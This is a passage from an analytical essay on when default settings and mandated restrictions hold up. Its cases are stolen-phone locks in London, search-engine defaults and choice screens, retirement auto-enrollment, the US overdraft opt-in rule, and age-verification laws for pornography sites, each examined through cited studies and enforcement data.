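The trade survived largely because stolen phones were exported. According to police data in The National's report, 75% of phones stolen in London go abroad, about a quarter of those to Algeria. Criminals can reactivate and resell a phone overseas within days, sometimes for more than it cost new in Britain. One smuggling network sent up to 40,000 phones to China in 2024 and 2025, around 40% of those stolen in London at the time, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*. The network paid street thieves up to £300 for each handset, and some later sold for as much as $5,000, according to the force's *Three plead guilty following major Met mobile phone theft investigation*.

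Activation Lock works wherever the phone is, so criminals who exported stolen iPhones still had to remove the lock or find a way to profit without removing it. They used illicit software that could reset a stolen iPhone so that dealers could sell it abroad as new, according to The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026). Some thieves watched a victim type in a passcode before taking the phone. With the passcode they could switch off Find My, the tracking feature behind the lock, and empty the victim's bank accounts, as MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026) explains. Others broke phones up for parts, since a locked phone still has a working screen and camera.

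Street thieves need to know little about getting past a phone's locks. Gangs paid children as young as 14 to snatch phones, and people further along the chain dealt with the locks. The reset software could be copied, and dealers could use it on phone after phone. A lock that is too difficult for most thieves therefore offers limited protection when they can sell the phone to someone who has the tool.

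The lock may have driven out amateurs and left the business to organized groups, but showing this would take figures on exports from before 2013. Phone theft may also have returned because phones have become more expensive and give access to more money, and because thieves on fast electric bikes are hard to catch. The London case shows that a default can stay in place on nearly every phone and still lose much of its value as a deterrent.

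### The pressure on phone makers in 2026

London's police then repeated what the American prosecutors had done. In March 2026 the Metropolitan Police commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, told phone companies to make stolen devices "unusable bricks" by June 1, or he would ask the government to legislate (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Met chief wants stolen phones turned to 'unusable bricks'*). His force wanted stronger identity checks and time delays before anyone could reset a phone, restrictions on selling parts without matching serial numbers, and a way to block a stolen device in every country.

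Apple, the leader, had again already started. MacRumors reported in February that it would turn on Stolen Device Protection for all iPhone users. This feature, introduced in 2023, requires a face or fingerprint scan for certain actions, so a passcode alone is no longer enough. Some coverage confused it with Activation Lock, an older feature. IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026) described Apple as having just switched on a kill switch by default, although Activation Lock had been the default since 2014.

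The threat of a law is a more plausible cause of the other steps, which came after the ultimatum. By June Apple had agreed to share information with the police about whether stolen phones came back into use. Police intelligence helped Apple identify and block the reset software. Rowley credited his ultimatum, but he had also been negotiating for more than two years, and neither he nor Apple has said which steps Apple would have refused without the ultimatum.

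The episode also shows how widely a change can spread when a product has a single version. A police force with authority in one city obtained a worldwide security change without a statute to support it. A change limited to British phone networks would have done little about handsets bound for Algeria or China.

Phone theft in London has fallen since, but most of the evidence suggests that policing contributed at least as much as Apple did. Offenses dropped by 12% in 2025, to 71,867, before Apple changed the default. They were 19% lower in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The News International attributes an 18% annual fall to iPhones, but the police figure covers all phones, so it doesn't allow the comparison between brands that was useful in San Francisco.

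From January to May 2026, London had 6,700 fewer offenses than in the same months a year earlier. Westminster, the central borough where police had concentrated their effort, accounted for 4,500 of that reduction. Offenses fell by 46% there and by about 10% in the rest of the city. A worldwide software change should make stolen phones less valuable in every borough. Westminster's thieves may have depended more on export than others did, but intensive policing is the simpler explanation for its larger fall.

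The decline did not speed up after Apple and the police announced their agreement in June. Subtracting the earlier months from the eight-month totals gives a fall of about 16% for June to August, compared with 21% for January to May. Three months is a short test, and handlers may take time to learn which phones they can no longer sell.

The number of stolen phones that criminals reactivate is a more direct test of the lock. Early reports are encouraging but inconsistent. In its June announcement, the Metropolitan Police said only that a "significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not come back into use. According to The News International, Rowley said that criminals had failed to reset the vast majority of phones stolen in recent weeks. IBTimes UK reported that reactivations had fallen by around 60%, but the police announcement does not include that figure.

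By October the police were reporting a new tactic, in which criminals contacted victims and either posed as trusted organizations or made threats to get the passwords that unlock their phones. Apple cannot prevent this by blocking a program, because the owner's password is supposed to unlock the phone. But the tactic is more work for the criminals, who need a password from each owner, whereas one reset tool had worked on thousands of phones. The police still want the government to consider a law, partly so that phone makers keep doing what they have so far done voluntarily.

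## When users keep a default and when they leave it

Phone owners have good reason to keep an anti-theft lock, so the phone case is a weak test of premise 2, that most users keep what they receive. A better test is a default that people don't feel strongly about, such as the search engine in a new browser. Many people keep such defaults, but a firm that wants them to switch can remove most of their reasons not to. People who actively want what a rule takes away are harder to keep on the default.

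### Why people stay

In *When Nudges Fail*, the law professor Lauren Willis (2013) reviews the research on why people keep defaults. Changing a default takes effort, or people expect it to. Many never get around to deciding, or don't notice there is a decision to make. Others take the default as advice, assuming their employer or the government chose it in their interest. People also get used to what they have, and they tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

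In one survey of employees who had stayed in a default retirement plan, about 38% said they had never got around to choosing, 28% said they lacked information about the options, 20% said they thought their employer endorsed the default, and 19% said they did not know they could leave it. Some gave more than one reason.

What leads users to leave a default depends on why they kept it. If they stay because switching takes effort, a rival can win them over by making the switch take one click. Users who stay out of inattention do so until something catches their eye, and users who treat the default as advice do so until someone they trust recommends the opposite. Willis describes an experiment that removed nearly all of these reasons to stay at once. Leaving the default was easy, free and obvious, participants had to decide on the spot, and they had no reason to read the default as a recommendation.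 Marking an option as the default then had little or no effect on what people chose.

### Paying people to try Bing

To separate the reasons in a real market, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited 2,354 Americans who searched the web on a desktop or laptop computer. They analyzed the 1,461 who met their conditions and stayed for two months. Of these, 96% mainly used Google. A browser extension recorded their searches, and the researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups:

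| Group | What happened | Bing's share of searches in the later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Participants learned how to change their browser's bookmarks | about 1% |
| Forced choice | Participants had to name the default search engine they wanted, and got step-by-step help to set it | 2.5% |
| Two weeks of Bing | Participants could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then faced a forced choice | 22% |
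| Two days of Bing | Participants could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and then got no further instructions | about 40% |

The last two groups include people who turned the money down.

Only 1.2% of the forced-choice group picked Bing, which raised its share of their searches from 0.7% to 1.9%. The forced choice removed the effort of switching and made everyone pay attention, so the low switching rate shows that neither effort nor inattention was keeping many users on Google. Most Google users believed it was better.

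But many of them had little experience of Bing. For $10, 58% of Google users switched to it for two weeks, and 33% of those who switched kept it when they chose again with no money at stake. Among people who stayed with Bing, 66% later said they did so because it was better than they had expected, and 57% because they had got used to it. So a default can also retain users by keeping them from learning what the alternative is like.

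Nobody reminded the two-day group to reconsider. Among those who took the money and switched, Bing's share fell from 100% to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. This slow decline fits inattention, with people noticing at different times, better than it fits effort. Switching back is as much trouble next week as it is today, so if effort were the obstacle, people would go back at once or not at all. When Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to all the groups, they estimated that the cost of switching was negligible and that 34% of users were persistently inattentive.

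The gap between 40% and 22% in the table overstates the effect of inattention, because 81% of people accepted the two-day offer, far more than switched for two weeks for the same $10. Among people who accepted and complied, Bing ended with 46% of searches in the two-day group and 35% in the two-week group. This smaller gap may understate the effect, since the two-week group had longer to come to like Bing. In the exit survey, 42% of the two-day users who still had Bing said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

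Of the few participants who had started with Bing, 14% switched to Google when they were forced to choose. Some Bing users had kept the default even though they preferred Google, while most people who had Google as their default wanted it anyway. A restricted product is usually in Bing's position, because more people would choose something else without the restriction. The fact that Google users stayed is therefore weak evidence of how well an imposed restriction would last, and the two-day group is the more useful comparison.

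That group suggests that a restriction could keep many of the people who are nearly indifferent to it. Many people were nearly indifferent, since an offer of $1 brought Bing's share to 31% during the two weeks, but even $25 brought it only to 74%. Users also tolerated some loss of quality. For some participants, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each Bing page. They rated Bing lower than others did, but its share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points. A drop that small could be due to chance, though the true fall could have been as large as 9 points.

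Users may keep a default even when they would prefer something else. Allcott and colleagues used their model to simulate making Bing the default in every browser. Bing's share rose by 39 percentage points, but the average user lost the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people stayed with Bing despite strongly preferring Google. Showing people a choice screen when they installed Google's Chrome browser raised Bing's share by only 1.3 points. If Bing was the default first and users saw the choice screen later, Google's share fell by 15 points and users were about as well off as before.

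The simulations depend on the model's assumptions. The experiment left out phones, and its participants answer online surveys for money, so they may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10.

### Choice screens on phones

*The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) suggests that forcing users to choose has a much larger effect. Since March 2024, a European Union law has required Apple and Google to show phone users a list of browsers to choose from. The study compared Firefox use in EU countries and in 43 others. From 15 months after the law took effect, Firefox use in the EU was 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android phones than it would otherwise have been. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the study's authors.

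The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Bing's share in the forced-choice group nearly tripled but stayed under 2%. Firefox also started small, averaging fewer than 900,000 daily users on iPhones across the EU over the study period. A choice screen can double a minor rival's usage while the great majority of users keep the product they already had. Akesson and colleagues had no figures for other browsers, so they could not measure how many people left Apple's or Google's.

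Their results show how much depends on how the regulated firm carries out a rule. Apple showed the screen to existing users when they opened its Safari browser, while Google showed it mainly on new or reset phones. Apple at first let people put off the choice by tapping "Not Now". From the fourth month to the tenth, Firefox use on iPhones stayed about 55% to 60% above the expected level. In the tenth month, December 2024, Apple released a version that removed the "Not Now" button, asked Safari users again and gave a newly chosen browser Safari's place at the bottom of the screen. By the thirteenth month, Firefox use was 98% above the expected level, although the law had not changed.

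*Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes an experiment that could fill the gap on phone searches. It has 15 groups, nine of them on iPhones. A small program changes the default search engine for participants, so they don't have to find the setting. Some get DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, without choosing it. Others choose from a list that puts Google last or leaves it out. The researchers were still collecting data when they described the design in September 2025, so there were no results yet to compare with the desktop findings. Participants have to remove the Google app for the duration, according to the consent form for Princeton University's *Search Engine Engagement Study*, and the follow-up comes after about two weeks. The results will therefore not show whether people would return to Google through its app, and they will cover less time than the two-month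 desktop experiment.

### Retirement saving

Lawmakers' enthusiasm for defaults came largely from retirement saving. American employers with a savings plan usually waited for employees to sign up, until some began enrolling everyone who did not object. In one study Willis cites, more than 85% of new employees took part after the change, nearly double the earlier rate. Participation rose most among people with lower incomes.

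Employees were more likely to stay in the plan than to keep its default savings rate. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) reports that about 60% of employees switched away from the old default of saving nothing, and that a similar share switched away from the most common automatic rate, 3% of pay. This is compatible with the 85% figure because an employee can change the rate and stay in the plan. An earlier study it quotes, by James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues, found that 65% to 87% of new participants saved at the default rate. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think such defaults weaken over time.

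*Smaller than We Thought?*, a later paper by Choi, Laibson and their co-authors, found that automatic enrollment adds less to people's long-run savings than the early figures suggested. Many employees withdraw their savings when they change jobs. As with London's phone locks, people can keep a default and still lose part of its benefit because of other events.

Even so, automatic enrollment got many people into a plan they would not have joined by themselves. Unlike other defaults, it also had the advantage that nobody with access to the employees wanted them to leave the plan. The companies that run the plans generally earn more when more people save, and employers have their own reasons to encourage saving.

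### The overdraft rule

American regulators copied the idea for bank accounts, where the firms did want people to leave the default. An overdraft occurs when a customer spends more than the account holds and the bank covers the difference. Before 2010, most banks covered overdrafts on cash withdrawals and debit card purchases without asking, and charged a fee. A federal study of banks in 2006 found that the median fee was $27 and the median card purchase that led to an overdraft was $20. The 14% of customers who overdrew most often paid over 90% of the fees and were disproportionately poor.

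In 2010 the regulators changed the default, citing research on retirement saving. Banks could then charge for covering a cash withdrawal or a one-off card purchase only if the customer had agreed to the service. If the customer had not agreed, the bank declined the payment and charged nothing. The old system still applied to checks and regular bills.

The regulators expected banks to resist, so they added protections. Customers had to actively agree, for example by ticking a box or telling an employee. The bank had to describe the service and its fees in a separate notice, confirm the customer's consent in writing and give the same account terms to people who refused.

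Willis shows how banks, mostly within these rules, took away the reasons people might have had for keeping the default:

- *Effort.* Banks sent out stamped reply cards, let people agree by pressing a button on a cash machine, and called frequent overdrafters at home. Saying no did not end the calls and messages. In one survey, almost half of the customers who had agreed said they did so at least partly to make the marketing stop.
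- *Inattention.* Some banks made customers answer yes or no before they could reach their accounts online. New customers often had to tick one box or the other, so ignoring the question was not possible.
- *Fear of loss.* Banks asked for consent before the rule took effect, when agreeing meant keeping the service people already had. One bank employee said that almost everyone agreed on hearing that this would keep the account "exactly the way it is now".
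- *Advice.* Several banks told customers that the majority preferred to have the service.

By the end of 2010, customers had agreed to overdraft coverage on 15% of accounts at a group of large banks that the federal consumer finance agency studied. Among people who had overdrawn more than ten times in the first half of that year, 45% had agreed, and 66% had at the banks where agreement was most common. By 2012, some of the large banks were signing up more than half of their new customers. Community banks that offered the service reported that 60% of their accounts had it.

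At the large banks, 85% of all accounts kept the default, but only 55% of the heaviest overdrafters did, and they were the people it was meant to protect. The formula for harm prevented assumes that a user's chance of leaving is unrelated to the amount of harm at stake. Here the two were related because customers who overdrew every week were worth far more to the banks, which tried harder to persuade them to leave the default. Retention across all accounts would therefore make the rule look more effective than it was.

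By one estimate, total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%. That figure is a poor measure of how many overdrafts the rule prevented, because it includes fees on checks and because the average fee rose from about $27 to between $30 and $35.

It is hard to conclude from a 2012 survey that the customers who agreed to overdraft service had a considered preference for it. More than 75% of people who had recently overdrawn said they would rather have a card purchase declined than pay a $35 fee. More than half of those who had paid a fee on a card purchase or cash withdrawal did not believe they had ever agreed to the service. Some may have forgotten, and Willis accepts that some customers may have been better off with the service.

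### When defaults fail

By comparing overdrafts with retirement saving, Willis arrives at four conditions under which a default tends to fail:

1. A firm opposes the default strongly enough to spend money on undoing it.
2. The firm can reach users at a time when they are able to leave.
3. Users find the decision confusing.
4. Users have no clear preference about it.

Confusion and weak preferences also help a default hold when nobody opposes it. People who are unsure tend to follow whoever is guiding them, and in a retirement plan that is an employer who wants them to stay enrolled. In *When Nudges Fail*, a summary on the law blog Credit Slips, Willis adds that a default and a campaign against it both make little difference when people know what they want and can easily match it to the options.

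The four conditions generalize from two main cases, and Willis does not treat the list as complete. Other examples also fit the first condition. In almost every American state, shareholders can by default claim damages from directors who run a company carelessly. Directors had an obvious interest in changing this, and 99 of the 100 largest companies had adopted a waiver. Similarly, Willis argues in *Why Not Privacy by Default?* (2014) that too many users will keep a default that lets websites track them, because firms favor it, while many defaults against tracking will fail because firms oppose them.

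The phone lock resembles retirement saving in that Apple wanted owners to keep it. A maker that disliked the lock could probably have persuaded many owners to decline it by surrounding California's setup prompt with warnings about forgotten passwords.

### Leaving without understanding

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that people who don't understand a choice may leave a default on a guess, which they call "uninformed opt-out". They distinguish the effort of leaving, such as filling in a form, from the effort of working out whether to leave. People tend to stay when leaving itself takes a lot of effort, but when the decision is hard to work out, they may skip that work and leave anyway. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar therefore expect uninformed opt-out where acting is easy and understanding is hard, as when a single click settles a complicated question about money or personal data. They argue that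 the common view that lack of information helps to keep people where they are, which they attribute to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, confuses the two kinds of effort.

In surveys of customers who had agreed to overdraft coverage, 60% said one reason was to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, although no such fee existed. Nearly two-thirds said they wanted to avoid bouncing paper checks, which the new default did not affect. Bank advertising encouraged both mistakes.

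Retirement saving is a less convincing example. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar count many of the employees who left the standard savings rates as uninformed, because even well-informed employees lacked all the information the decision requires. By that standard, hardly anyone makes an informed decision about retirement. An employee who raises a 3% contribution because it seems too low may not have done the calculations, but understands the choice better than a bank customer who is trying to avoid a fee that doesn't exist.

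Sunstein's view and theirs can each be right, depending on whether anyone prompts the user. In the search experiment, the two-day group heard nothing more about switching, and many people who did not especially want Bing still had it two months later. The banks' customers, by contrast, constantly heard about overdrafts. If a rule works mainly because users don't think about the default, a firm can undermine the rule by making them think about it, even if it doesn't help them think well.

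### Requirements that users cannot waive

A rule can avoid much of this trouble by reducing what the firm gains when customers give up the default. A 2009 law set a similar default for credit cards, barring companies from charging a fee for spending over the card's limit without the customer's consent. The companies opposed this too, but most made little effort to talk customers out of it. Willis attributes this to separate rules that in effect capped the fees at $35 a month, a cap customers could not waive. With the fees capped, most companies stood to earn too little to justify the cost of getting consent.

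Regulators can also try to protect the default, for example by making it harder to leave or by restricting what firms tell customers. Willis doubts that this would work well. American law protects commercial speech, which limits how far regulators can control a firm's sales pitch. A default that is harder to leave is also closer to a requirement, so it offers less of the freedom of choice that made a default attractive.

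When a leading firm doesn't want a restriction, a built-in requirement is more effective than a default setting that the firm can persuade users to change. Television makers that disliked the V-chip still had to install it, and they couldn't avoid this by persuading customers to accept a set without one. But a requirement also binds people who have a good reason to refuse it. The bank regulators chose a default partly because they thought a small group of customers would occasionally need an overdraft to make an important payment.

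A requirement also blocks only the ways of leaving a default that the firm controls. If the law had banned overdraft fees on card purchases altogether, banks could not have sold overdraft coverage for them, but a customer who was short of money could still have gone to a payday lender.

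## When users want what the rule takes away

Most bank customers who gave up the overdraft default did so after a bank pushed them. Visitors to pornography sites need no push, so a default there can fail even without the determined corporate opponent in Willis's conditions. Since 2023, 25 American states have passed laws that make these sites check visitors' ages. The results are the strongest evidence against premises 1 and 2, because sites with about half the audience ignored the laws, and most of the viewing on the other sites continued by other means.

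### The laws and the sites

Louisiana's law took effect first, on January 1, 2023, and most other states copied its wording. The laws generally apply to websites where at least a third of the content is pornographic. These sites must check a government ID, a credit card or something comparable, not just ask users to tick a box marked "I am over 18." In Louisiana, a site that fails to check ages this way risks private lawsuits and state penalties of up to $5,000 a day. The industry challenged such laws as a violation of free speech, but the Supreme Court upheld the Texas version in June 2025.

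Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone, adults included, in 23 of the 25 states. In Louisiana it uses an outside company to check ages, and in Ohio it argues that the law does not apply to it. The next two largest sites, XVideos and XNXX, carried on as before.

Checking ages may drive away almost as many people as blocking a whole state. *Appendix*, a collection of figures from the Free Speech Coalition, the industry's trade body, cites a researcher who found that 1.7% of visitors would complete a check with methods such as uploading an ID. The site JustFor.Fans reported 2.25%. The coalition fought these laws in court and had good reason to pick discouraging numbers. But if they are roughly right, a site that verifies ages loses nearly all its visitors and also pays for the checks.

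Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, suggest that Pornhub's fame also mattered. Pornhub had already been through a scandal over videos of child abuse, and they think it wanted to avoid another while leading the industry's legal fight. The less well-known XVideos and XNXX belong to a Czech company, and it was unclear whether American states could sue foreign firms. Foreign ownership can't be the whole explanation, though, because Pornhub's owner, Aylo, is Canadian.

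Pressure from the authorities affected even Pornhub. Texas could enforce its law from November 2023, when an injunction ended, but Pornhub stayed open there until March 2024, 17 days after the state's attorney general sued its owner, Aylo. XVideos and XNXX faced little legal trouble before 2025, so in practice they were followers, although they were among the biggest firms in the market and the laws formally covered them.

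### Where 100 hours went

Brown and his co-authors used records from Comscore, a company that measures internet audiences through volunteers who install software that logs which websites they visit and for how long. The data cover about 550,000 users from January 2022 to December 2024. They include visits through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a person in Texas appear to be in another state or country. Comscore knew where its volunteers lived, so it still counted VPN users in their home state.

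Using a method called difference-in-differences, the researchers compared the change in viewing in states where Pornhub had shut down with the change over the same weeks in states where it had not. If viewing fell by two minutes a week in the first group and by half a minute in the second, they would attribute a minute and a half to the restrictions. The 15 states they studied lost access at different times, so a state could serve as a comparison until Pornhub shut down there. The staggered dates also make coincidence a less likely explanation, since another cause would have had to affect each state around the week of its shutdown. The researchers followed each state from 16 weeks before the shutdown until about two months after it.

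For the 25 largest adult sites, which had about three-quarters of all viewing time, they found:

| What happened to every 100 hours of earlier viewing | Hours |
|---|---|
| It was already on sites that never complied | about 50 |
| It continued on compliant sites, mainly through VPNs | 30 |
| It moved from compliant to noncompliant sites | 10 |
| It stopped | 10 |

Coverage was therefore about 0.5. Of the 50 hours on compliant sites, 30 continued through circumvention and 10 through substitution. That leaves 10 hours, a retention of 0.2. Coverage times retention is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. Applying the formula's last factor would subtract the determined users twice. The result measures viewing, not harm, and viewing by adults is legal.

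Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, while time on all adult sites, including more than 200,000 small ones, fell by 8%. A regulator that monitors only the firm its rule covers can easily overestimate the rule's effect.

Brown and colleagues had to infer the VPN figure because Comscore's data do not show when a VPN is on. They counted whatever time remained on compliant sites as VPN use. That includes time from people who saw only the shutdown notice on Pornhub, and from adults who legally passed an age check on another site, or on Pornhub itself in Louisiana. The researchers expect these groups to be small. To the extent that they are not, the laws worked better than the table suggests, since an adult who passes a check has complied with the law.

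The measurements also covered only two months. Total viewing fell by about 0.2 minutes per device per week in the first month and by about 0.5 in the second. The researchers describe the effects as stable over several weeks, but by these estimates the overall reduction was still growing when they stopped measuring.

### What the panel misses

The panel includes only adults, although the laws are meant to protect children. It also misses private browsing, such as Chrome's Incognito mode. Private browsing does not get around a block, because the site can still detect the visitor's location. The missing data would distort the result only if people used private browsing more after the shutdown. The researchers looked for a sign of this in visits to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that appeals to people who care about privacy, and found no increase.

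Desktop and laptop computers made up 87% of the devices, while Pornhub says 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. The volunteers also knew that Comscore was recording them. These are good reasons not to treat 10% as the national figure. But total viewing fell by no more than 15% in any group the researchers examined, on phones or computers.

The 10% also measures how much viewing ended, which mostly reflects habitual users, so it is a poor guide to how many people stopped. Among devices that visited adult sites at all, the heaviest third averaged 37 minutes a week and the lightest third about eight seconds. If every light user had stopped, the total would hardly have changed.

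A 20% retention rate would not carry over to other markets either. Adult sites are free and much alike, so users lose very little by switching. Someone moving from a closed AI model to an open-weight one may lose more.

### What people searched for

Studies of Google searches found the same pattern of avoidance. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared each state that passed a law with a "synthetic" version of that state, a weighted mix of states without such laws. Three months after the laws passed, searches were down 51% for the main compliant site, up 48% for the main noncompliant site and up 24% for VPNs.

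The first two figures are percentages of different amounts, so they don't show that nearly everyone switched sites. In the Comscore panel, Pornhub lost 0.76 minutes per device per week and XVideos gained 0.32, so the gain replaced only about two-fifths of the loss. Google's public data can't be used to make this comparison. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), explains that Google reports interest in a search term on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to its peak, and does not give the number of searches.

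Search data have other gaps. People who know a site's address can go there without searching. Google also judges location by internet address, so a Texan who searches for Pornhub through a VPN server in New York counts as a New Yorker, which exaggerates the fall in Texas. But Lang and colleagues found that searches for these sites rose and fell with estimates of actual visits. Their results are good evidence of which way people moved, but not of how much total viewing changed.

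Ford (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, followed searches for longer and found that searches for "VPN" jumped by about 47% in the week Pornhub blocked a state, then faded over roughly 20 weeks. Searches for "free porn" stayed about 25% above their earlier level. People may have kept using their VPNs after the searches faded, since someone who has installed one doesn't need to look for it again.

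### If every large site complied

XVideos and XNXX together had about three-quarters of the viewing time on large noncompliant sites. If those two had complied, coverage of the 25 largest sites would have risen from 51% to 88%. If all 25 had complied, coverage would have been 100% and, with retention still at 20%, viewing would have fallen by 20% instead of 10%.

Retention would probably not have stayed the same, however, because the people who moved from Pornhub to XVideos would have found XVideos restricted too. In 100 hours of fully covered viewing, the observed pattern implies that 20 hours would stop, 60 would continue through VPNs and 20 would look for an open site. The result then depends on those last 20 hours:

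| What the 20 hours do when no large site is open | Total reduction in viewing |
|---|---|
| All continue through VPNs | 20% |
| They split between VPNs and stopping, as the other 80 did | 25% |
| All stop | 40% |

These figures are illustrative, and the true answer could fall outside their range. One VPN subscription would give access to every large site, so more people might buy one, and the reduction could be less than 20%. Regular users of XVideos might also be more or less attached to it than Pornhub's users were to Pornhub.

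Small sites are another unknown. Few people moved to them in the Comscore data, but XVideos and XNXX were still open, so users had little reason to look further. Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please*, which examined the million most popular websites in August 2025, detected age-verification services on fewer than 15% of self-described adult sites in Georgia and Texas. That figure is a minimum, and the method would probably miss a site that blocks the whole state. It still suggests that users would have had plenty of other sites to use.

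The same researchers found age-verification services on more than 500 websites in New York, which has no such law, compared with more than 1,500 in each of the other two states. Some sites evidently found it easier to check everyone, just as California's carmakers had found it easier to build one kind of car. The laws therefore missed most adult sites where they applied but still affected some users elsewhere.

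Some supporters want to move the age check from adult sites to devices, where the market is more concentrated. EPPC (2025), a conservative think tank in Washington, proposes that phones and computers confirm the owner's age and pass a simple signal to websites. By its figures, Apple and Google have 99% of the mobile market, a far larger share than any adult site has of the adult-site market. Aylo also favors checks on devices, which would shift much of the work to other companies.

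A signal from the device would reach the website even if the user had a VPN on, so it could affect the 30 hours that got around the American blocks. But Brown and colleagues point out that people could still go to noncompliant sites. A site that ignores the law can also ignore the signal, so high coverage among phone makers would not by itself produce high coverage among websites.

### Nationwide checks in Britain

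The United Kingdom provides a partial test of wider compliance. Since July 25, 2025, its Online Safety Act has required pornography sites to use "highly effective" age checks nationwide, and a single regulator, Ofcom, enforces the rule. XVideos and XNXX, which ignored the American states' rules, have age checks in Britain.

By June 2026, all ten of the most popular adult sites and 64 of the top 100 had age checks, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). The figure for the top 100 was up from 41 in August 2025, and another 10 blocked British users. Ofcom had opened investigations into the providers of 88 sites, nearly three-quarters of which then added checks or blocked British users. It had fined seven providers, one of them £1.35 million. Wider enforcement therefore increased the use of age checks among the most popular sites.

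It is harder to say how far the rule raised coverage across the whole market. Ofcom estimates that Britons visit around 20,000 pornography sites and that the ten largest receive only about a fifth of all visitors. Among the 200 most popular sites, about 90% of the busier ones had age checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of the less busy ones. Since January 2026 the number of top-100 sites with checks has been falling, as sites without them have climbed the rankings. Some of the early gain in coverage is therefore being lost as users switch to sites without checks.

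Compliant sites lost many visitors. Pornhub said its British audience had fallen by 77%, according to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. That would still leave 23%, many times the completion rates the American trade body cited. Easier checks may partly explain the difference. On the British sites that Ofcom studied, 68% of completed checks used software that estimates age from a picture of the user's face, so most people did not have to upload an ID.

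The checks cost little, with a median of about 6 pence each. Sites lose much more when visitors leave, especially free sites that depend on advertising. Some of those visitors go to competitors that have ignored the law, so each site that complies makes it more profitable for others not to. Even Pornhub stopped accepting new users on its British site in February 2026, including those who could prove their age.

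Ofcom estimates that daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third between the start of the checks and January 2026. This is much more than the 10% fall in the American panel, but it doesn't prove that the British checks had a larger effect, because Ofcom's estimate misses people who connected to a VPN before opening a site. Daily users of VPN apps in Britain rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million. The American panel would have shown a fall of about 40% if it had missed all VPN use. British adults do need a VPN less, however, because most large sites will admit them after a check.

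Some of the decline is probably real. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 47% of adults said they had watched less pornography since the checks began. People may not report their viewing accurately, and a fall in adult viewing was not the law's purpose. An adult who passes the check and watches as much as before has kept the default. A large fall in traffic could mean that the checks keep children out or that they burden adults, and Ofcom's traffic data do not separate the two.

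### Children who were not looking

Defenders of the laws can accept nearly all of this and reply that the checks were never meant to stop a determined adult with a VPN. According to the BBC, Ofcom described the British law's main purpose as preventing children from being able to "easily stumble across porn". A nine-year-old who follows a bad link does not want what the check takes away, and so has no reason to get around it. For that child the check works like Lessig's wire fence, and retention could be close to 100%.

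The American study can neither confirm nor refute this, because it included no children and measured hours of viewing, to which an accidental visit of a few seconds would add almost nothing. The indirect evidence is mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, and teenagers may resemble them. But on desktop computers, viewing fell more in households with children than in those without, perhaps because children had stopped viewing on the family computer.

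Ford weighed the protection of children against the burden on adults and concluded that the laws probably do more harm than good. He calculated that there are about 25 adult viewers for every viewer aged 13 to 17. If a law deters the same share of both groups, the harm it prevents for each teenager must be at least 25 times as large as the benefit it takes from each adult. But Ford counted only teenagers who seek out pornography and left out children who come across it by accident, the ones these defenders care about most.

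Even with high retention among those children, coverage is incomplete. In an American state where XVideos is open, an accidental click can lead there as easily as to a blocked site. The state laws also exempt websites where pornography is only a small share of the content, which leaves out most social media. In Britain, Ofcom tested general searches for pornography in May 2026 and found that 33% of the first-page results on Google led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users.

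Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about children. It tracked the devices of 701 British children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026. In that time, 8% visited a pornography site. Half of those children, 4% of the total, reached at least one site without age checks, and the rest reached only sites that had them. Since 87% of visits lasted less than 30 seconds, many children probably met an age check and left.

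Many of these children had been looking for pornography. Of those who visited such a site, 62% arrived from a search engine at least once, which is about 5% of all the children in the study. Another 3% visited but never came from a search engine during the month, and some of them may have arrived by accident. A figure that low is consistent with successful checks, but we can't tell whether accidental visits used to be more common, because Ofcom changed its methods after an earlier round of tracking and doesn't consider the two rounds comparable.

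Five children visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8 after it introduced checks, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy had used only Pornhub in the first round. In the second he tried 25 sites and spent about twice as long on them in total, nearly half of it on one site that had no check. Five children are too few to generalize from, but adults in the United States made the same substitution.

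One other child in the second round accounted for more than half of the time the children spent on pornography sites, so Ofcom left that child out of its averages. None of the seven sites the child used had an age check.

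## Whether a few people who bypass a rule cause most of the harm

When use is as uneven as it was among the children Ofcom tracked, most of the conduct that worried lawmakers can continue even if nearly everyone keeps the default. Under Premise 3, this is not the usual pattern, because the people who bypass a rule do not cause most of the harm.

Whether a few people who bypass a rule cause most of the harm depends on how the harm arises. Harm that is not concentrated in a few people is usually *additive*, meaning it builds up from small contributions by many ordinary people. If a bypass can be copied, a problem limited to a few experts can spread to the general public.

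### Medicine packaging

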